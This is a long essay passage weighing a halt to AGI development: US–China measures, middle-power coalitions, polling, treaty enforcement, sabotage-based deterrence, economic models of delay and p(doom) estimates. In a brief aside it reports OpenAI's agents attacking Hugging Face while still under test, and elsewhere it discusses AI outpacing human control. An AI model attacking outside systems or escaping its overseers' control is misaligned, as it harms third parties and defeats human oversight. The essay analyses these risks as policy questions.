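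The day after the meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had rejected the idea of guardrails two months earlier.

| Measure | What it does | Does it limit development? |
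|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Exchanges views and perhaps testing methods | No |
| Incident channel | Lets each government alert the other | No |
| Military pledge | Keeps a person involved in major operations | No, it limits one use |
| "Joint guardrails" | Undefined | Unknown |
| White House accord | Creates company controls and audits | No |
| US chip rule of 16 November | Restricts Chinese access to advanced chips and servers | Yes, but only China's |

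The chip rule is the only measure in the table that directly slows anyone down. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Commerce Department increased its scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. Nvidia's H200 remains the most advanced chip that Chinese customers can buy with a licence. Bessent says they have ordered few because China is trying to build its own chips, which he thinks are many years behind.

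This kind of limit may make a joint limit harder to agree on. It gives China another reason to complete its own supply chain, and a halt would be much easier to enforce while China still needs foreign machines and parts. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. But a China short of chips has less to lose from a freeze that also binds the United States.

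Channels for sharing information sometimes come before real limits. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a ban on all but underground nuclear tests less than two months later. But by then they had been negotiating about tests for years. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, at the summit of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. A proposal with a number in it, such as a threshold for reporting training runs, would be a first sign of movement towards limits.

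### What has moved governments so far

Failures and attacks have pushed governments towards safety measures. Trump announced joint guardrails after a series of technology outages that led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and after midterm elections in which voters of both parties opposed the unchecked growth of data centres. The timing doesn't prove that either event changed his tone, and his policy on data centres hardly changed. He still wants companies to build them in the United States, though he told communities to make the companies pay.

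Espionage has had the opposite effect. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after admitting to a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of being a Chinese agent and possibly smuggling chips. The scandal exposed a disagreement in the cabinet over chip sales, and Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, thinks such divisions are driving the latest export controls. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent presents an American lead as the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese models. An AI-assisted attack by a foreign state could therefore strengthen the case for racing, whereas an accident at an American laboratory is more likely to support restraint.

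The British government's own experts have also warned about AI. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a letter from the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The institute believes, while "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham added that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, and that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

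### The Manchester compact and the middle powers

Burnham wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, when Britain hosts the group's summit. His principles include human control, transparency and independent verification of how companies develop AI. The compact has no text yet, and his principles don't limit AI capability.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact would have a wider reach than an agreement among Britain's allies. But the group works by consensus and its declarations aren't legally binding, so either government could weaken the text or ignore it. The summit may also come too late, because the more dangerous swarm of agents that Amodei fears could arrive before it. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until then to act.

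Countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union might not have to wait for the two superpowers. They could refuse to let a company sell its models unless it proved that it developed them safely. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, proposes a coalition that would use trade restrictions to pressure countries outside it, including the superpowers. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

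A company can avoid a condition on sales in one market by selling elsewhere. In 2024 Apple delayed its new AI features in Europe and Meta withheld some models there, while both continued their releases in the United States. To slow development, the coalition would have to make access depend on how a company behaves everywhere. It might admit a company's products only if inspectors could see all of its frontier training, including models it uses only internally. If the coalition provided a quarter of a company's sales, the company would lose that quarter every year by refusing, so it should accept a short delay to all its models. It would probably refuse an indefinite halt, which investors might consider worse than losing Europe. The threat would have less effect on a Chinese developer that gives its models away, because it has fewer sales to lose.

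The middle powers have more control over the machines and parts needed for chips, many of which come from Dutch, German and South Korean companies. Together these countries could stop most growth in frontier compute within a few years, though they couldn't stop developers from using chips they already own. But most middle powers depend on the United States for defence and trade, which makes it difficult for them to act. Trump has also said he will penalise American companies that build data centres abroad, which would reduce the AI infrastructure that other governments could control.

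The middle powers may be more useful as inspectors. Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year. If the middle powers agreed to develop trusted tests and train people to run them, the United States and China could use those tests and staff if they later wanted limits.

### What the public wants

Most Americans say they would accept slower AI development to keep safety rules. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if this meant reducing those rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and nine percent chose speed.

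The Future of Life Institute asked about stronger measures in a poll of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It found that 64% opposed building superhuman AI now, including some who would never allow it and others who would wait until it was proven safe. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so its figures deserve more caution than Gallup's, but its results are consistent with Gallup's.

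Poll results depend on the question asked. After the open letter of 2023, YouGov found that 58–61% of Americans supported a six-month pause, depending on the wording. In the same month Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, worded the question differently and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Gallup's question made the choice easy, since few people will argue for fewer rules on data security. A more useful poll would ask whether the United States should stop if China didn't, or if stopping delayed new medicines. Someone who wants safety rules could reasonably answer no to both.

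Even a large majority often fails to change policy. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002. When about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. They also found that wealthy people and organised interest groups had much more influence than average citizens. Other scholars dispute how much more, partly because rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same things. Halting the development of large language models would require a policy change, and some of the world's richest companies would oppose it.

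Elections give politicians a stronger reason to act than polls do. The midterms of November 2026 showed how unpopular AI had become, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). Trump has responded in part by ordering federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in official communications, and he says the stock market regulator will soon make the term mandatory. Opposition to data centres could still slow construction, whatever voters think of superintelligence. But when a local council rejects a data centre because of its noise, the project moves elsewhere, and that might satisfy voters who want lower electricity bills.

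### Enforcing a ban on a country that refuses

Supporters of a ban expect that some country will stay out or cheat. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let members respond in steps, starting with measures such as trade restrictions and economic sanctions. If those failed, members could sabotage a project through cyberattacks or seize shipments of chips, and finally use military force to destroy the hardware. The treaty calls for each response to be proportionate and to limit harm to civilians.

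Sanctions have a mixed record. A study by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged them at least partly successful in about a third of cases in the 20th century, and the political scientist Robert Pape argued that even this figure was far too high. North Korea built nuclear weapons under some of the heaviest sanctions in the world. But sanctions on chips may do better than average because they don't depend on changing a government's mind. A small country that can't buy advanced chips can't train a frontier model unless it finds a method that needs far fewer of them.

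Force is the hardest part of enforcement to defend. In his 2023 essay for Time, Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. To illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers, suppose a strike on a data centre has a 10% chance of starting a war that kills a billion people, which amounts to 100 million expected deaths. If the strike removes a risk that the data centre would cause the deaths of all 8.3 billion people alive, it saves more lives than it takes, on average, once that risk exceeds about 1.2%. If the country rebuilds elsewhere, so that the strike only halves the risk, the threshold rises to 2.4%.

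Yudkowsky puts the danger from superintelligence far above either figure. A government that puts it at 0.1% would not carry out the threatened strike, and the target would know that. The threat works only if governments already share much of his view of the danger, in which case fewer of them would need threatening. Yudkowsky answers critics who accuse him of calling for violence by comparing the strike to enforcing any law, because governments would announce the rule in advance and never attack a country that obeys it. That is a fair answer for countries that have signed, but a country that never accepted the rule would probably see the strike as an act of war.

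The argument also applies better to weak countries than to strong ones. The United States and China together could stop almost anyone else. But if one of them refuses, the other can't treat it as a rogue state without risking nuclear war. This is why the draft treaty depends on both of them leading it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals, because it could dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and everyone might die if it loses control. Its rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and since each state knows this, none should try to build superintelligence.

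They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, perhaps by having an insider spoil a training run. It could move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and then to physical attacks. To keep such a conflict limited, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested that states build data centres far from cities and explain in advance how they would escalate. States could continue to develop and use AI under MAIM as long as none made a bid for dominance, so it isn't a halt.

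MAIM has an advantage over a treaty because it relies on abilities that major powers already have and on their distrust of each other. Its main weakness is that nobody knows what counts as a bid for dominance. Nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM a government would have to strike first, based on intelligence about what a rival's chips were doing. OpenAI sells a model that it rates "high" for self-improvement, and a nervous rival could already call that a bid. A more patient rival might wait too long, since the last half of the takeoff takes only about three months in Gan's model.

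A successful attack may also achieve little. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later installed many more. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded that Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger, secret weapons programme. Fear of sabotage would likewise encourage states to bury or scatter their data centres, which would make any later agreement harder to verify. Attacks on chip factories would have longer-lasting effects than attacks on a training run, but a strike on TSMC would be an attack on Taiwan.

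Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strongest reply would be that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so it's better to have clear rules for it. That is a good reason to tell rivals where the limits are, and an incident channel like the one agreed in September could help a government explain that a failed training run was an accident and not an attack. But fear of sabotage might not hold back a government that believed it was months from a decisive lead.

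### Who would control the enforcers

A government strong enough to enforce a halt might abuse the power. It would know where every large cluster was and which researchers to watch, and it could run a secret project while closing everyone else's. China would have little reason to trust the Super Intelligence Force to police a halt, because the force's purpose is to keep America in the lead. Americans might also worry about giving the head of the intelligence agencies control over who may use advanced computers.

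Supporters of a halt answer that the race also concentrates power, because the winner would control superintelligence, which would give it far more power than the right to inspect data centres. That is true if somebody wins and keeps control of the system. If superintelligence is further away than supporters think, the world would have given inspectors their powers without having prevented anything worse.

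Sharing control among governments makes abuse harder. The draft treaty requires both American and Chinese approval for larger training runs, so neither could use the inspections to get ahead alone. Other countries would still have to trust both. Giving more governments a veto would protect those countries better but would also let any of them block enforcement, as Moscow could under the biological weapons treaty.

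## What delay costs and what it buys

Even if governments could enforce a halt without abusing their power, they would have to decide whether the benefits of delay outweigh the harms. Each year of delay postpones whatever good AGI would do, including cures for people who will otherwise die that year. It also gives researchers another year to make a catastrophe less likely.

### The simplest break-even

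About 60 million people die each year out of some 8.2 billion, or 0.7%. Suppose AGI would end all these deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. If we count only people alive now, waiting a year gives each person, on average, a 0.7% chance of dying before AGI arrives. The wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

The exact figure is lower, because AGI might have killed some of those people anyway. If the risk is *p*, the break-even is about 0.7% × (1 − *p*). This gives 0.6 percentage points when the risk is 20% and 0.15 when it is 80%, so the more dangerous AGI is, the less safety progress it takes to justify waiting.

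Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes a similar calculation in an essay on what he calls capability restraint. He adds a 0.1% chance each year that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, destroys civilisation. He concludes that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, and he thinks researchers could achieve that reduction annually for years, though maybe not for decades.

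The sum depends heavily on the assumption that AGI would end death. Most people who die in a given year are old. If AGI's cures would give each of them only ten more years, while extinction would take an average of 40 years from each person, the break-even falls below 0.2 points. Even if the cures take a decade to develop and test, delaying AGI by a year still delays each of them by a year, so how quickly they arrive matters less than it seems to. The harm from waiting depends more on how many deaths AGI would eventually prevent that ordinary medicine and existing AI would not.

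The calculation also assumes that delay makes AGI safer, that nothing else gets worse in the meantime, and that AGI has only two possible outcomes, though there may be more. Its most contested assumption is that people who haven't been born yet don't count.

### If future generations count

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom argued that if future people count, delaying advanced technology is an enormous loss, because the energy of the stars could support vast numbers of lives and is going to waste. But he concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1% of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that lowering the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

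Nobody could safely wait that long, because something else might destroy civilisation first. Suppose that AI starts with a 20% risk of catastrophe and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. With Carlsmith's 0.1% a year for other disasters, it pays to wait until the risk from AI is about 1%, which takes nearly 30 years. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is much more worried about a world without AI. He puts the chance that it ends in death or severe decline within a century at over 50%, against about 20% for AI destroying the world. Spread evenly, 50% in a century is about 0.7% a year, and the best wait falls to about 11 years. (Alexander expects most of this danger to come late in the century, which would make an early delay cheaper.)

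*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) makes the same kind of comparison and finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also warns that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept a higher risk. If so, spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger, because it could persuade such people to launch AGI sooner.

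### Bostrom's case for people now alive

More than twenty years after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considered what would be best for people alive today in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He objects to comparing superintelligence to Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play roulette is safe. He compares it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

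His first model has only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

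The second model allows for waiting. If the launch comes after *t* years, the average number of years a person has left is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second multiplies their chance of surviving until then, the chance that the launch goes well, and the 1,400 years that follow if it does. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ afterwards (1/1,400). The risk of a catastrophic launch starts at *p*₀ and falls at the rate *r*. If safety research removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*). The best time to launch is

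*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or immediately, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. For a starting risk of 20% and a tenth of the risk removed each year, *r* is 0.105 and the expression is 1.07, so the best wait is eight months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits for other values:

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
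|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

A long wait is best only when the risk from AGI starts high and falls slowly. If it falls quickly, a short wait is enough. If it hardly falls at all, waiting usually achieves little, and people die in the meantime.

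The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year because that produces an average of 40 more years of life. In reality, most people's risk of death is low until late in life. The 170,000 deaths a day that he cites amount to less than 0.8% of the population each year, under a third of the rate in his model. With a death rate of 0.75%, the same formula lengthens the eight-month wait to about 11 years, though the true answer would be somewhat shorter because people's death rate would rise as they aged. If a 20% risk shrinks by a tenth in the first year, it falls by two percentage points, which is about the break-even at Bostrom's death rate but more than three times the break-even at the real one. If the starting risk is only 5%, it falls by half a point in the first year, and launching immediately is still best.

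Another problem is that few people want only to maximise the average length of life. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of the population that a launch would kill. Hardly anyone would accept a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years, but it would count as better in the model than leaving everyone with 40 years, because the average would rise to 56.

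Bostrom's later versions partly meet this objection by giving extra years less weight in a life that is already long. In the choice between now and never, the weighting he uses would lower the acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%. He also discounts future years by 3% a year, which favours waiting, and assumes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good, which favours hurrying. With all three changes, a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting 8.4 years, when the risk would still be about 21%.

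Even if only the living count, their interests differ. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait than people who are young and comfortable. Bostrom therefore thinks that giving priority to the worst off would mean launching sooner. But many people also care about their children and about whether humanity survives them, and the main models leave out these concerns.

Häggström, the mathematician who criticised Anthropic's 14-day wait, calls Bostrom's paper a case for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances (*Full Speed Ahead*). But Bostrom says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

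### How much risk is extra wealth worth?

The economist Charles Jones examined a different benefit, faster economic growth. In the main example of *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), society decides how long to use advanced AI, which raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of ending humanity.

Jones starts from what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of death, which implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times an average person's yearly consumption. A 1% chance of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% that AI adds. But extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer, so they will give up more of it to stay alive. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the 1% risk then cancels out the 10% gain.

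How soon they reach that point depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists measure with γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being has a ceiling. At γ = 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a 33% chance of extinction. At γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If the danger is 2% a year instead of 1%, the cost starts at 12% of consumption and society should never use the AI.

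In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI, and a successful AI might also halve the death rate. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

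For someone with a γ of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, while longer lives justify a large one, because the value of extra years isn't capped in the way the value of extra consumption is. With Jones's discounting, halving the death rate raises the value of a life from 50 years to about 67, which alone justifies a 25% risk of death. A government that expects AI mainly to make people richer should therefore be much more cautious than one that expects it to lengthen their lives.

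Jones also finds that caring more about the future can increase the acceptable risk. With a γ of 2, discounting the future much less lowers the highest acceptable risk of adopting an AI that brings unlimited consumption from 7% to 3% if lives stay the same length. If the AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises that limit from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer too. The apparent conflict with *Astronomical Waste* arises because Jones's society must adopt the AI now or give it up forever. If it could wait ten years and adopt a safer version, nearly all those later generations would still get their longer lives. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay for as long as the risk can still be reduced.

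Houlden (2024) extended the model to allow pauses. According to an August 2025 correction, an error had made the code return solutions that were not the best overall, and results from the corrected code showed that pauses were worthwhile for some inputs. Results this sensitive are more useful for understanding the trade-off than for setting a date.

### What researchers could do with the time

All these calculations need a figure for how fast safety research lowers the risk, and nobody has measured it. Carlsmith's basic argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. He argues that developers will fail if they don't have enough time at each stage to make the next generation of AI safe, so anyone who accepts that they could run short of time needs a way to slow down. He expects AI systems to do much of the alignment research, because human researchers are scarce and slow, but those systems would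 need time too.

Carlsmith doesn't think one long pause would solve the problem for good. He prefers a series of checks, in which developers must show that each new level of capability is safe before continuing. The required standard would depend on the harm further delay would do, and might have to change if unapproved projects were catching up. He therefore criticises advocates who would wait for something like a formal proof of safety, or who support restraint even when the risk is 1% or less without asking how fast it is falling. On the figures used earlier, a 1% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year falls by only 0.1 percentage points in the first year, well below the 0.7 points needed to justify delay if only living people count.

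The value of the extra time also depends on whether researchers have the right models to study. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose argued that theoretical work done before advanced models existed had been worse than useless, because it led researchers into dead ends that still confuse the field. Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, her main example, had got some things right and had described something like the direction alignment research later took. Their disagreement suggests that theory can help but experiments on real systems help more.

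Bostrom makes the strongest version of this case. He expects a burst of progress once AGI exists and researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and lowers it to about 10%. Another year would remove only half a percentage point, so a short pause is best even with the lower, real death rate. If the risk starts at 50%, it is still 26% after 1.3 years, and another year would remove 1.3 percentage points. Bostrom would still launch at that point, but with the real death rate and no discounting, the pause should last about six years.

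His advice is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Tests during the pause would let developers adjust its length. In the same scenario, if developers begin without knowing how dangerous their system is, the best policy leads to an average wait of 1.4 years when the true risk starts at 1% and 8.9 years when it starts at 99%. The wait is longer for more dangerous systems because they fail more tests.

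This plan assumes that AGI does no harm until somebody launches it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. A system capable of causing a catastrophe might do so before the pause began. Thieves could also steal it, and a government could put it to military use while researchers were still studying it. So the most productive time for research may also be the most dangerous.

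Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion from the difficulty of alignment. They would stop AI research and look for ways to make people more intelligent, perhaps through genetic engineering, so that more capable researchers could work on it. That would require a halt of decades. Carlsmith thinks such a long halt would be very hard to maintain, partly because better algorithms would let others catch up. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects the first few years of a pause to be the most valuable for alignment research, and they are also the easiest to secure.

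A halt could still let researchers experiment on today's models, which are far more capable than those of 2023. This would test how much safety work can be done without a stronger model. If that work stalled, governments could allow one more carefully controlled step in capability.

Getting permission for that step could be difficult under an international agreement. Carlsmith points out that a national regulator can read a company's secrets and keep them from its competitors. An international body would probably include Chinese and American staff, so each government would expect anything it submitted to leak. The leading country might have to give up its lead in algorithms to get a new model approved, and secret projects elsewhere could use what leaked.

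### Would a pause lead to a sudden jump?

Opponents of a pause argue that it would build up a compute overhang, which would replace gradual progress with a dangerous leap. If developers stop training for two years while compute keeps doubling every six months, as in Gan's example, they end up with 16 times as much. If training efficiency also triples every year, it improves ninefold, and the first training run after the pause could use 144 times the effective compute of the last run before it.

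The leap wouldn't make AI more capable on a given date than it would have been without the pause, unless the pause sped up work on chips or algorithms. But the world would lose the models in between, so researchers couldn't find faults in weaker systems before building much stronger ones, and the public would have less time to adapt. The objection is therefore weaker if people can learn a great deal about safety from the models they already have, rather than mainly from each new generation.

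The figure of 144 is probably too high, because a pause would also slow progress in chips and algorithms. But demand for inference would still support some chip production, so governments that wanted a long pause would also have to limit chips, as the hardwired plan does.

Governments could also lift the limit gradually. If the largest permitted run doubled every three months, developers would need almost two years to use up a 144-fold overhang, and they could study a new model at each step. Belrose doubts that governments would be this patient, because countries outside the agreement would be catching up and political pressure to end the pause would grow. The overhang objection is a good reason to plan how a pause ends and to keep it short if chip production continues, but it gives little reason to reject a pause that also limits chips. Bostrom's own late pause would also build up an overhang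 if companies kept adding chips while they tested AGI.

### Would careful developers lose ground?

A pause does more harm than good if it hands the lead to someone much more reckless. Suppose that a careful developer's AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, that a pause would lower this to 15%, and that a reckless rival's AGI has a 30% chance. If the careful developer would otherwise certainly have come first, the pause reduces the danger only if the rival has less than a one-in-three chance of overtaking. (These numbers are invented.)

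This objection applies mainly to pauses that some developers can ignore. A leader that pauses alone can avoid most of the problem by resuming in time. Bostrom considers this one of the more attractive kinds of pause because it ends by itself. An agreement that binds every serious competitor could last longer, but poor enforcement would bring the problem back.

Carlsmith adds that extinction isn't the only risk. If democratic countries slow down and authoritarian ones don't, an authoritarian government might gain permanent military and economic dominance. He thinks people who worry about AI safety have often been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. He also shares the worry that enforcing restraint could concentrate power.

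### Dangers that grow during a pause

Waiting does more harm if the world becomes more dangerous in the meantime. Carlsmith expects AI that already exists to make biological attacks easier, perhaps faster than defences improve, and Bostrom adds the dangers of drones, political instability and war. In the scenario above, if AGI starts with an 80% risk, the best wait falls from 6.3 years to 2.6 when Bostrom doubles the death rate during the pause. A medical breakthrough that let people expect to live much longer would have the opposite effect, because they would lose less by waiting for safer AGI.

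These dangers affect when to pause as well as for how long. Carlsmith notes that if near-AGI systems would make the world much less stable, it may be better to stop before anyone builds them. That conflicts with Bostrom's advice to reach AGI before pausing, and the choice between them depends on whether a stronger model would help safety research more than it would help people who want to misuse it.

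A pause could also use up the political support for a later one. If governments stopped development too early and saw no benefit, they might refuse to stop again when it mattered more. Bostrom warns that people who call for a pause could lose credibility if nobody listens and no catastrophe follows.

### A pause that never ends

Some temporary restrictions become permanent. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett gave the example of the ban on nuclear tests above ground. Bostrom compares repeatedly extending a pause to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait a little longer. The people in charge of a pause might keep extending it because they are usually young or healthy enough to benefit from waiting, even though others are not.

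In Bostrom's model, never getting AGI would be almost as bad as extinction for people now alive, because they would live about 40 more years instead of 1,400. If a pause lowered the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%, a 6% chance that the pause became permanent would cancel the benefit. People who put future generations first would judge a permanent ban differently, because humanity might survive for a very long time without AGI, though it would still face other dangers.

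Alexander thinks a permanent ban is unlikely, since a laptop will eventually be enough to train advanced AI. A forecasting tool he used in 2023 predicted advanced AI by 2040, and even with the strictest computing limits he could enter, the predicted date moved only to 2070. Roughly two billion people alive today could die during a 30-year delay, but the delay would matter almost nothing compared with the billions of years considered in *Astronomical Waste*.

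## How the future of AI came to be described as utopia or ruin

Most calculations about delay compare an AGI that goes very well with one that goes very badly. People have described the future of AI this way since at least 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. He called this an "intelligence explosion", and the machine that started it would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

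*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that Good made this conditional on people being able to keep the machine under control. He was hopeful about that in 1965, and his article opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced with "extinction".

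The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) made the idea more precise by defining an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. As a rule of thumb, he proposed maximising the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning one that avoids such a disaster.

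This rule sorts every possible future into two classes, both much broader than utopia and extinction. A world that survives but stagnates for ever counts as a disaster, while a poor and quarrelsome one counts as okay if it can still improve. Popular versions narrowed both classes. Tim Urban's widely read 2015 essay on the blog Wait But Why was titled *The AI Revolution: Our Immortality or Extinction*, and the physicist Stephen Hawking said in 2016 that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity".

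By then Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had brought the subject to Silicon Valley. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a critical history by O'Sullivan, credits the book with turning "fringe internet philosophy into mainstream discourse". The heads of the AI companies soon described both extremes. Altman said in January 2023 the bad case was "lights out for all of us", and he has also written that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Hassabis expects "an era of maximum human flourishing" if AGI solves the problems he hopes it will. Lindsay (2025) compares such talk to religious prophecy in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. He notes that even *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project, has just two endings, one where AI makes life wonderful and one where it wipes out nearly everyone.

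### One number for the end of the world

If the only possible outcomes are utopia and ruin, a forecast can be given as a single number, the probability of ruin. People on LessWrong and similar forums called this number p(doom), after the mathematical notation for probability, and the term spread well beyond them after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. It reached the general news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, publicly agreed that the danger was real. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reported a surge of questions about p(doom) that week.

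The estimates are hard to compare. Those below come from the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* The Swedish professors' estimates come from Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

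| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction | Within a decade | None stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | None stated | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Within three years | No regulation or joint slowdown |
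| Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, Sweden | 60–80% | Extinction or a similar permanent loss of control | By 2050 | None stated |

Williams's figure is 70% in three years, and Hubinger's is 10% in a decade. If the danger is spread evenly over each period, these come to about 33% and 1% a year, a much wider gap than the sevenfold difference between the original figures. Williams's figure also assumes that governments and companies do nothing, while Hubinger's presumably includes some chance that they act.

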